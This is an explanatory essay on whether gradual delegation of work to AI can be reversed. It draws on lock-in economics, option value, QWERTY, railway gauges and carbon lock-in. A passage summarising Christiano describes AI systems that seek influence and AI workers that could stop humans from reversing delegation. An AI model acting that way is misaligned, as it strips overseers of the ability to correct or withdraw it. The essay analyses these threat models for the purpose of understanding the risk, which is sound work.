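# Whether Gradual Delegation to AI Can Be Reversed: Mechanisms and Historical Analogues

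## The claim that slow change can be corrected

Gradual delegation to AI means handing tasks or decisions to AI systems in many small steps, each of which can look sensible on its own. For example, an assistant that used to suggest wording for emails starts to send them, or a program that used to flag suspicious payments starts to block them. Researchers disagree about whether people could later take such work back. A common and fairly natural view is that slow change is safe because it leaves time to notice mistakes and undo them. Critics think that many small steps, each easy to reverse when it is taken, can add up to an arrangement that people can't abandon without serious disruption.

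An imaginary benefits office has sixty caseworkers who decide claims for disability support. In the first year, the office buys an AI system that drafts the decision letters. The caseworkers still read every file and decide every claim, and if the drafts are bad, the manager can cancel the subscription on a Friday and have people writing letters again on Monday. In the third year, the system decides the simple claims itself while caseworkers check a sample. This works well enough that the office stops replacing people who retire. Faster decisions bring more appeals, and in the fifth year the system takes over the first round of those too.

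By the seventh year, eight caseworkers remain, and most of them have never decided a claim from scratch. The office has redesigned its forms to make them easier for the software to read. Parliament has cut the legal deadline for a decision from eight weeks to three days because the system can easily meet it, and the treasury has spent the money saved on salaries elsewhere. Then an auditor finds that for four years the system has wrongly refused people whose illness comes and goes.

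Undoing the first step would have taken a weekend, but undoing all of them means hiring and training some fifty people, rewriting the forms, asking Parliament to restore the old deadline, finding the money, and reopening four years of refusals, many of which the same system upheld on appeal. New claims keep arriving in the meantime. The exit cost of a system is the money, time and harm it takes to stop using it and do the work another way. In this office it grew every year, although no single step looked large.

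### The optimistic argument

An optimist would answer that the story leaves out everyone who would have stopped it, including the claimants' lawyers, the tribunal judges, and the local reporter whose cousin lost her support. The optimist argues that change is slow, harms show up while the delegation is still small, and institutions respond to harms they can see, so people correct errors before the errors grow too large to correct.

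The reasoning is older than AI. Its classic statement is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), in which the American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps. He opposed what he called the root method, in which officials first settle their aims and then analyse the policies that might serve them. In the "branch" method, according to teaching notes from the University of Utah, officials work out aims and actions together through a succession of limited comparisons.

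Lindblom gave four reasons why a policy-maker who moves in small steps avoids "serious lasting mistakes". First, the policy-maker learns from earlier steps what further similar steps will probably do. Second, small steps avoid big jumps that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Third, each new step tests the predictions behind the last one. Fourth, the policy-maker can often remedy a past error fairly quickly, and more quickly than if the steps came far apart. *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), a blog post on American defence procurement, quotes the passage at length as a model for how the Pentagon should run its research programmes.

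Three of these reasons concern learning. Only the quick remedy concerns undoing a step, and Lindblom qualified it with the word "often". The learning also depends on the next step resembling the last. In the benefits office it did not, because a good record at drafting letters is weak evidence of how well a system will judge appeals. Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) separates Lindblom's attack on comprehensive planning from his argument for small steps, and judges that the attack has held up well. But if officials cannot foresee the consequences of their policies, they also cannot foresee which small step will be hard to reverse.

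The fullest version of this argument about AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI may transform the world as electricity did, but that it will also take decades to spread, as electricity did, and will stay under the control of people and institutions. In a slide deck on the paper, Narayanan writes that the effects will come "Over decades" and, on how prepared society is for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

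Their case for slowness depends on distinguishing four things that people tend to conflate, each with its own speed limit: the invention of AI methods, the building of products, the decision of a person or firm to use them, and their wider spread through society. They note that the gains from electricity hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to work out new layouts, job descriptions and ways to train people. For AI, they cite a survey from August 2024, now more than two years old, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also listed about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending, and found mostly statistical techniques that were decades old.

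On early harms, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. In their example, a robot that broke traffic laws to get its owner paperclips quickly would not get as far as running a factory. They also describe a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its test scores were good partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was using information that reflected the doctor's own diagnosis. The example only partly supports the premise, because the failure came out after hospitals had started to use the tool. Doctors could also check the error, since they usually learn whether a patient had sepsis. A claimant wrongly refused a benefit may give up, and the office would then record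 the case as closed without learning of the error.

As examples of institutional correction, proponents of this claim cite the curbs on trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010 and the setbacks of careless self-driving car companies. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies also once competed by skimping on safety. Proponents argue that this competition ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of their carelessness.

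Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that everything gradual is reversible, and they list many things that could go wrong slowly. They describe social media as a case in which market forces did not protect the public and regulators were slow to act, partly because nobody could firmly trace a given harm to a given product. They worry about a "pacing problem", in which regulation trails technology even at today's speeds. They think that entrenched discrimination, concentrated power, a declining free press and democratic backsliding deserve more attention than machine takeover if AI is a normal technology. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also grant that requiring a person to approve every AI decision tends to lead either to rubber-stamping or to the firm losing to a less careful competitor, which is roughly what happened to the caseworkers. They rely instead on audits, monitoring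 and automatic cut-offs.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Resilience in this sense means adapting to change while protecting what matters, and does not require restoring what was there before. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis in similar terms, saying that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are "many points of leverage" along the way. They also say that AI is not going away.

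The optimist's second, better answer is that the benefits office can correct the system without bringing back sixty caseworkers. It can have the supplier fix the system, pay the people it wronged, and hire an outside auditor. Often that will be enough. But the office needs someone who can tell whether the fix worked, and in the seventh year it has few people left who could. It also needs a supplier with a reason to listen, and a customer that cannot leave has little to bargain with, so the ability to correct a system depends at least partly on the ability to stop using it.

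Narayanan (2026) later defended the framework in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Until then, the claim is that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map, as The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) put it when introducing him. But several of those technologies are ones that no society could now remove.

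### The reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, made this point about computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) quotes at length, he argued that once people have built a computer deeply enough into a structure, they can no longer remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He called this virtually a tautology, but a useful reminder that introducing computers into some human activities may be an irreversible commitment. His historical claim was more contentious. He thought that post-war society did not need the computer to survive, but that American government and business embraced it so eagerly that it became essential to a society it had by then shaped.

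Weizenbaum's argument reverses the first optimistic premise. If dependence comes from rebuilding an organisation around a machine, then slow change gives people more time to rebuild, and dependence more time to deepen. When factories switched to electricity, owners spent decades changing floor plans, hiring and training. That work explains both why the gains came so late and why nobody could afterwards go back to the steam engine and the central drive shaft without tearing the factory apart.

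In a response published with Carr's essay, the writer Kevin Kelly replaced the word "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage, and it still read as true. Kelly argued that printing and writing also became indispensable and displaced what came before, and that people are better off for it, so irreversibility alone is no reason to worry. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats "irreversible" as another word for "bad", but it doesn't support the argument that slow change can be corrected. Kelly expects the change to turn out well, so that nobody will want to undo it. The chance to have second thoughts makes slow change reassuring only if people could still act on them, and on that question Kelly agrees with Weizenbaum.

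In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gives reasons to doubt that harms will show up in time. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, from goals that are harder to measure, such as less crime or more real control over resources. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is much better at achieving measurable goals. In his account, people notice for a while when a measure stops serving its purpose, and they fix the measure. As the systems grow more complex, these fixes become too hard for people to make unaided, so they automate that work too, using systems that are also optimized for some measure.

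In this scenario, there may never be a point when most people agree that something has gone wrong. Many of them are getting richer, and thoughtful people disagree in good faith about whether AI-run companies are any worse than those run by people. Some countries do slow their delegation to AI, and they fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's post concerns AI systems that come to seek influence because influence helped them do well in training. He suggests that people may not respond seriously until they get a clear warning, and that if they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. This is a problem for Lindblom, because the prompt correction of minor errors that is supposed to make small steps safe could also remove the evidence that would justify a larger retreat. By the end, leaders keep their "nominal authority" but find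 that the institutions beneath them no longer respond, as when a commander gives an order and nothing happens.

Two years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why a society that had delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers could not reverse the change. It would have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could stop it from trying. The first is the benefits office's problem, and it can arise without any machine resisting. The second depends on a failure of alignment, and Christiano presents the whole 2019 scenario as what may follow if people do not solve alignment. He explains how the scenario could happen but offers no data on how likely it is.

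Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without the misaligned machine. Their thesis is that step-by-step replacement of human work and judgement could permanently end human influence over society, even if no AI system ever plots to seize power. They build it from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
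2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also, less visibly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these holds weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
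5. The systems depend on one another, so that a failure in one can worsen the rest. Economic power, for example, buys influence over policy, which brings more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the change may not be enough to stop it. People who wanted to protect human jobs would turn to the state or to public opinion, but the companies that gain from replacing workers would be spending their growing wealth to influence both. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to heed its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Fast economic growth could hide the change from anyone watching the usual statistics, and firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to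 firms that did not.

They add a mechanism they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop training for work they expect AI to do, and employers stop paying for the training, before AI can do the work. If that is right, delegation can start to become harder to reverse before it has happened.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues support it with two figures for the United States: consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed around 60% for over a century. These figures are good evidence that the economy has depended on people, but also that it continued to do so through a hundred years of automation, which is the optimist's point. Kulveit and colleagues openly acknowledge that their argument therefore holds only if AI is different in kind and can replace people across nearly all mental work, not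 just in particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic.

Both camps expect competition to squeeze out human review of each decision, but they disagree about what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor think that regulators can end such a race, as they did with steamboats. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulators will stay outside the race. Steamboat companies were never in a position to replace voters, civil servants and the tax base all at once, as AI might be.

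### Cost, time and the right to withdraw

Part of this dispute comes from treating "reversible" as a yes-or-no property. Hardly any delegation is absolutely irreversible. Given enough money and years, the benefits office could go back to pen and paper. A more useful question is how much money and time it would take to do the work another way at a standard people would accept. The same delegation can be easy to reverse in its first year and very hard in its seventh, even if the law and the contract stay the same.

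The formal power to withdraw a delegation therefore differs from the practical power. The minister in charge of the benefits office has the formal power throughout and could sign the order in an afternoon, but whether that would do any good depends on the exit cost. A delegation has reached practical irreversibility when people still have the right to withdraw it but the exit cost is too high for them to do so. Christiano's commander is an extreme case. More commonly, someone gets a quote for leaving and then renews the contract.

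Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extensive delegation does not by itself amount to disempowerment, as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions capable of revising the arrangement. In its seventh year, the benefits office has the decision rights, at least on paper, but it has lost its fallback, a working alternative that can take over when someone withdraws the system. The appeals process, which should have revealed the fault, runs on the same faulty system.

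As the exit cost rises, an organisation will put up with larger errors. Leaving makes sense only if it costs less than the harm the error would do by continuing. Suppose the error at the hypothetical benefits office does £2 million of harm a year. If leaving costs £1 million, it is justified when the error would otherwise last more than six months. If leaving costs £30 million, the error would have to last more than fifteen years. The claim that errors get corrected therefore holds only for large errors. Even that is too optimistic, because it assumes that one party weighs the harm against the exit cost, when here the claimants bear the harm and the office would pay to leave.

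More money can only partly shorten the time needed to reverse delegation. A government can find £30 million in a week if it has to, but it would need two years to train fifty experienced caseworkers, and people who depend on the benefit cannot wait that long.

A ratchet is a process that makes each step easier to take than to undo. The office's hiring freeze was one: leaving a post empty saved a salary at once, but filling it again later meant advertising, training and another fight over the budget. At least five processes can work as ratchets. Increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, can keep a whole population on one system even when a better one is available. Sunk infrastructure, such as power stations and pipelines built for fossil fuels, keeps an old system cheap to run, while replacing it means paying for new equipment. Deskilling,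 where people lose a skill through disuse or newcomers never learn it, removes the people who would be needed to do the work again. Competition puts whoever withdraws first at a disadvantage, and where machines act in fractions of a second, as in automated trading, it also leaves no time for a person to step in. Finally, an arrangement that makes some people rich, as taxi licences did for their owners, gives them a reason to defend it and the money to do so.

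## When small steps stay reversible: option value and increasing returns

Suppose the benefits office could return to its third year, when the system decided only simple claims and most of the caseworkers still had jobs. Keeping those caseworkers until the system had proved itself would cost money, and the treasury would reasonably ask what benefit justified the expense.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that an owner might develop before anyone knew how much people would later value it. An owner who waits can still build if the wilderness turns out to be worth little, but one who builds cannot get it back if it turns out to have been worth a lot. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, even to an owner who doesn't mind taking risks. The French economist Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

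Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value", because "option value" already had another meaning in their field. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD gives three conditions for it: the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before committing.

### The price of a fallback

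Some invented figures, in millions of pounds, illustrate this for the benefits office. If the office automates fully, it gains 10 now. Later it gains another 10 if the system is sound (probability 0.7) or loses 30 if the system has a serious fault (probability 0.3). If the office instead keeps enough caseworkers as a fallback, it gains only 6 now because it still pays their salaries. But it can wait to learn whether the system is sound, and then either automate fully or drop the system with no further gain or loss.

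If exit is impossible, full automation is worth 10 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 30) = 8. The fallback is worth 6 + (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 13.

The fallback is worth more than full automation only because the office learns from checking the system. Without that information, the office would stop, which yields 0, rather than automate later, which loses 2 on average. The fallback would then be worth only 6, less than full automation, so an office that never checks the system wastes the money it spends on spare caseworkers. With the information, the fallback is worth 13, so the option value is 13 − 6 = 7.

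Now suppose the office can leave full automation at an exit cost of k, where k is at most 30. A fault then costs k instead of 30, and full automation is worth 17 − 0.3k.

| Exit cost k | Full automation | Keeping the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 13 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 13 |
| 12 | 13.4 | 13 |
| 14 | 12.8 | 13 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 13 |

Full automation earns 4 more than the fallback at the start but carries a 30% chance that the office will have to leave and lose k. It is therefore the better choice only if 0.3k is less than 4, which means k must be below about 13.3. Caution isn't always right, because when k is small the office should automate and see what happens. If the chance of a fault were 10% instead of 30%, full automation would be better by 16 to 15 even if the office had no way to leave.

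But k can change. Suppose it rises by 2 with each small step, such as a few caseworkers leaving, the office redesigning a form or Parliament shortening a deadline. After six steps k is 12 and full automation is still the better choice. After the seventh it is 14, and the office would have done better to keep its fallback. Nobody would notice anything at the seventh step, because the system runs as before and the savings are just as large. Each step takes 0.6 off the value of full automation, but that loss doesn't appear in any budget, because the office pays the exit cost only if it leaves. A manager who counts each step's savings but not the 0.6 loss will approve any step that saves anything.

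The example also makes learning look easier than it often is. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), the economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Software is often different, because some faults show up only in real use, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis tool. If a cautious trial has a probability q of revealing the facts, the fallback is worth 6 + 7q, which beats an irreversible automation worth 8 only if q is above about 29%. A trial that is too small or too badly monitored to find the fault may not be worth running.

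Hanemann's later paper, *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), adds that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when people can choose any degree of development, not just all or nothing. Gradual delegation is also a matter of degree, so the theory supports estimating the exit cost at every step better than it supports a general rule of waiting.

### Adoption as a random walk

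How hard it is for the office to leave the system depends on everyone else's choices as well as its own. If most benefits offices use the same system, new recruits already know it, consultants specialise in it, and other agencies send their files in its format. An office that leaves gives up these advantages, which are an example of increasing returns. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the standard model of where increasing returns lead. He published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after setting out the mathematics in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

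In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. All of them get more out of a technology that more people have already adopted. In a numerical example from *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, adopters get a payoff of 10 from the technology they naturally prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose.

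At first everybody follows their own taste, so A's lead over B moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss. This is called a random walk. Suppose A has reached 80 adopters and B has 59, and the next arrival prefers B. B would be worth 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 to this adopter, but A would be worth 8 + 8 = 16, so they choose A. Everyone who comes later also chooses A, which adds to the lead. A lead of 21 is therefore an absorbing barrier, a point from which the random walk cannot return. There is another barrier at the same distance on B's side.

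According to the theory of random walks, a market that starts with no adopters takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average to reach one of the barriers, and either technology is equally likely to win. A lead of only 10 raises A's chance to about 74%. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the distance to the barriers depends on the strength of people's own preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter, so a larger gain brings the barriers closer. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 would decide the outcome, after 121 adoptions on average.

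Other technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because engineers use the best dam sites first. When one of these technologies gets ahead, the market drifts back towards an even split, and a modest tax or subsidy has an effect whenever a government introduces it. Lindblom's small corrections work well under these conditions. Under increasing returns, the same subsidy works only early on, so Arthur concluded that "timing becomes all-important". When A's lead is 21, any subsidy over 0.1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it, but when the lead is 100, the subsidy has to exceed 8.

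The distance to the barrier is measured in adoptions, not years. If ten organisations adopt a technology each month, 441 adoptions take three years and eight months. If a hundred do, they take less than five months. If a university team needs two years to find a serious fault in the laboratory, only the slower rate gives it enough time. But if the fault shows up only after 500 organisations have used the system, slower adoption delays the discovery as well as the barrier, and the discovery still comes too late. So slowness helps only if someone learns about the problem and acts on it before the barrier. That is more likely when some of the evidence comes from sources that don't depend on further local adoption, such as audits, research or other countries' experience.

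Neither technology in this version of the model is better overall, so it matters little to society which one wins. Arthur also described a case where it matters a great deal. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 1 more for every ten adoptions. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter takes A, and so does everyone after that. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead. Even someone who knows this will choose A, because B is worth only 4 while it has no users. This is lock-in, which is path dependence (the dependence of today's options on the order and accidents of earlier choices) so strong that people do not adopt a better alternative even when they know about it.

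The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real markets contain people who would profit from preventing this. The owner of B could sell it below cost until it caught on and then raise the price. Puffert replies that somebody would have to know in advance that B will turn out better, and usually nobody knows that about a new technology. Arthur's model leaves out such owners, as well as adopters who wait or coordinate with each other. Arthur wrote in 1983 that whether its results apply to the actual economy "remains to be empirically proven".

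### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known test is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington took over the manufacturing in 1873, but the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals had found ways to avoid jamming altogether, and some offered more sensible layouts.

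Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the industry standard, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it. David identified three causes: the machine had to match what the typist had memorised, a layout became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily unlearn it. Since manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, they adapted to typists, who could not easily change their habits.

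David also argued that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s suggesting that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout.

They retold their case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their speed rose by 75%, against 28% for 18 typists who got more practice on QWERTY. But the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, but averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which made the QWERTY typists' improvement look smaller. Dvorak, who held the patent, was the Navy's top expert in such studies and reportedly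 ran this one himself. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed over 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about the Navy's figures, but they are less convincing on the history. Puffert points out that they never addressed David's main explanation, the typing schools, and gave no evidence that the makers of rival machines had offered similar training. He also cites an estimate by the design researcher Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, while the studies Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put the gap at 2% to 6% at most.

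With a gap this small, hardly anyone should switch. In one company's 1973 test, six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of training on Dvorak. At that rate, it would take about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to recover the training time. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the market did not fail, because switching would cost more than it is worth. They may well be right that the outcome is efficient, but they and David agree that typists will stay with QWERTY.

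Anyone can now change the layout of a computer keyboard almost for free, yet few people do. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak's layout has no real advantage. David's account would also predict it, because it holds that the obstacle to switching was the typists' training rather than the machines.

QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that an early lead can last for more than a century, but poor evidence that it does much harm. Britain's coal wagons are stronger evidence of harm. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that replacing the railways' small, antiquated wagons with modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Scott also found that few customers benefited from the small deliveries that another historian, Van Vleck, cited in the wagons' defence. Yet the wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both the railways and the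 mines after the Second World War. The country as a whole would have gained from replacing them, but no single company could have done so profitably. Mining companies owned many of the wagons, the law required the railways to carry these or pay compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

### Railway gauges and Collingridge's dilemma

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is one such choice that is costly to undo. The engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramway where he had learned his trade. His rivals to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway wanted 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. According to Puffert, many engineers today would choose a broader gauge if starting again, but do not think the improvement would justify the cost of converting.

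Different gauges on neighbouring lines have caused more trouble than the choice of any one gauge. In 1850 the United States had 9,000 miles of track in five gauges. This was "of no real concern", according to Invention & Technology's *One Gauge*, because there was no national network for the lines to join. By 1860 there were over 30,000 miles of track, and by the 1880s most of the South still used a 5-foot gauge while nearly everyone else used Stephenson's, so goods could not pass easily between the two.

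The South's railroads then converted 13,000 miles of track to a gauge that standard trains could use, on 31 May and 1 June 1886. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* uses freight records to show that the change caused a large shift of traffic from steamships to rail. Although the conversion took only two days, the companies had agreed on the plan months earlier, and they could agree because they belonged to a cartel. A railroad that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, the cartel let the companies coordinate the change and recover its fixed cost.

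The Southern railroads did reverse an entrenched choice, but they were joining the majority. Puffert finds no significant part of the world where railways have escaped their early gauges. Where countries settled on a single gauge, it was one of the earliest. Spain, whose gauge differs from France's, has not paid for a conversion estimated at $5 billion. An office that switched from an unusual AI system to the most popular one would also be joining the majority, but one that went back to human caseworkers while every other office stayed automated would be more like a railroad that left the common gauge on its own.

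Americans in 1850 could have agreed on a gauge fairly cheaply, but they had little reason to. David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee why they should. By the time they see the harm, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive.

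The argument from option value assumes that the facts arrive while there is still a choice to make. If people learn about a technology mainly by using it widely, their knowledge and their exit cost grow together, which is a serious difficulty for the argument. In the benefits office, it matters whether the auditor's report arrives before or after k passes 13.3. Collingridge still saw hope for control, and recommended choosing technologies whose errors are cheap to correct and then looking hard for the errors. The Southern railroads also show that people can sometimes act late, if they have an organisation that can share out the cost.

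### Arthur's model applied to AI

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adapts Arthur's model to people deciding how carefully to check an AI's work. Hila's scale runs from users who accept a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasoning themselves to users who accept whatever the system produces unless an error is obvious.

Hila treats the choice between careful use and delegation as a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two translators competing for the same clients might each earn 3 if both check the AI's drafts. If only one checks, the other delivers sooner and earns 5, while the careful one earns nothing. If neither checks, clients stop trusting translations and each earns 1. Each translator earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. (The figures are invented, but they rank the outcomes as Hila does.) Hila calls the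 result "delegation lock-in", in which careful users stop checking because most people have stopped and checking puts them at a disadvantage.

The payoff from delegating is P(n)/C + rn, where n is the number of people who already delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the benefit from each additional person who works the same way. In Arthur's model, a technology improves as it spreads, but Hila assumes that quality falls once adoption passes some level, because errors circulate unnoticed and people lose the ability to spot them.

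People could keep joining while the results get worse. Suppose quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.02 with each new user, effort is 2, and each earlier user adds r = 0.03 to the benefit of fitting in. The first user gets 10/2 = 5. After a hundred more join, quality has fallen to 8, but the payoff has risen to 8/2 + 3 = 7. If r were only 0.005, the payoff would have fallen to 4.5, making delegation less appealing. The payoff rises only if the benefit of fitting in grows faster than quality divided by effort falls.

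Hila measures neither of these. The paper assumes the payoffs, the level at which quality begins to fall and the value of r, and it contains no data on how real users behave. It is also slightly inconsistent, because quality falls with every new user in the formula but can rise at first in the text. Hila does not treat delegation lock-in as inevitable, since a stubborn minority of careful users could survive, or institutions could change the payoffs with audits, penalties and rules on disclosing AI use.

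The assumption about quality is the most doubtful part, because AI developers keep releasing better models, which could raise quality faster than careless use lowers it. Translators would then lose little by not checking, and the dilemma would mostly disappear. But rn would still grow with every new user, and a translator who went back to working without AI would give up all of it.

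## Sunk infrastructure: fossil fuels

Keyboard layouts and railway gauges are hard to change mainly because people need to use the same standard as everyone else. Power stations are also hard to replace because they last for decades and stay cheap to run. Fossil fuels are therefore a hard case for anyone who expects slow change to be easy to reverse. The switch to coal and oil took more than a century, and scientists warned about the harm long before much of today's equipment was built.

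### How ordinary investments added up

In 1885 the petrol engine seemed unlikely to succeed because it was noisier, dirtier, more complicated and more dangerous than its rivals. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and luck also helped. For example, a petrol car won a race in 1895, which led the manufacturer Olds to switch to petrol engines. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) uses the history of cars and power stations to explain how industrial economies came to depend on fossil fuels. Unruh calls this persistent dependence carbon lock-in. It keeps out cleaner technologies, even when they seem to cost no more, because machines and institutions have developed around each other.

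Mass production made petrol cars cheaper and drove most manufacturers out of business. The United States had 1,900 firms making them in the 1890s and a few dozen by the 1920s. The surviving firms organised themselves around the engine. General Motors, for example, divided engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for a part such as the ignition or the fuel system. A company organised this way keeps improving its petrol engines, but hardly anyone in it has the job of replacing them.

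Other industries then grew up to serve the car. Manufacturers needed glass, rubber and petroleum, while drivers needed roads, service stations and motels. The YMCA and automobile clubs set up schools for mechanics, and universities opened departments of highway engineering. Cement makers, paving-brick makers and motorists' clubs lobbied for roads. Governments taxed fuel and spent the money on more roads, which led to more driving and more fuel tax revenue.

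The electricity system grew in a similar loop. Regulators approved new power stations, the larger system made electricity cheaper and more reliable, customers found new uses for it, and regulators approved more stations to meet the demand. Officials who backed an unproven technology could lose their jobs after a blackout, so familiar designs were safer for them. The way companies financed investment also helped established technology. American companies funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings, so the firms with the most to invest were those already doing well from existing technology.

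Countries became dependent on oil without anyone having to choose that outcome. Each road, training course and fuel tax made sense given what people had already built, much as it made sense for Parliament to shorten the benefits office's deadline once the software could meet it.

Unruh gives a narrative account of carbon lock-in, without a formal model or an estimate of how long it should last. He insists that lock-in is not permanent and can only delay a system's replacement, pointing out that electric light replaced gas light, which had replaced whale oil. In a sequel, Unruh (2002) argued that escaping lock-in may take forces from outside the system.

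### Why a paid-for power station keeps running

In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues attribute the persistence of fossil fuels partly to large capital costs and long-lived infrastructure. *Assessing carbon lock-in* adds that such equipment may be costly to build but is relatively cheap to operate. Some invented costs, in pounds per megawatt-hour of electricity, show why that matters.

| | Building cost still to pay | Running cost | Total |
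|---|---|---|---|
| New coal station | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| New wind or solar farm | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Existing coal station | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A company that needs a new source of power should build the wind farm, because its power costs £60, compared with £85 from a new coal station. A company that already owns a coal station should keep running it, because that costs only £40. The other £45 went into building the station and is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover by closing it. Companies can therefore choose clean power every time they build something new and still keep their old coal stations running.

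Three things could change the owner's mind. If wind power fell below £40, the owner would save money by switching. If the station needed an overhaul costing £15 per megawatt-hour, its cost would rise to 55, and a small further push would close it. A government could also charge for carbon. A coal station emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) per megawatt-hour, so closing the gap of £20 takes a carbon price of about £22 a tonne, or less than £6 if the overhaul is due. (The example ignores the cost of covering windless evenings, which would raise all these thresholds.)

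Bankruptcy often does not close a power station. If the owner cannot repay the money borrowed to build it, a new owner can buy it cheaply and run it at the same £40.

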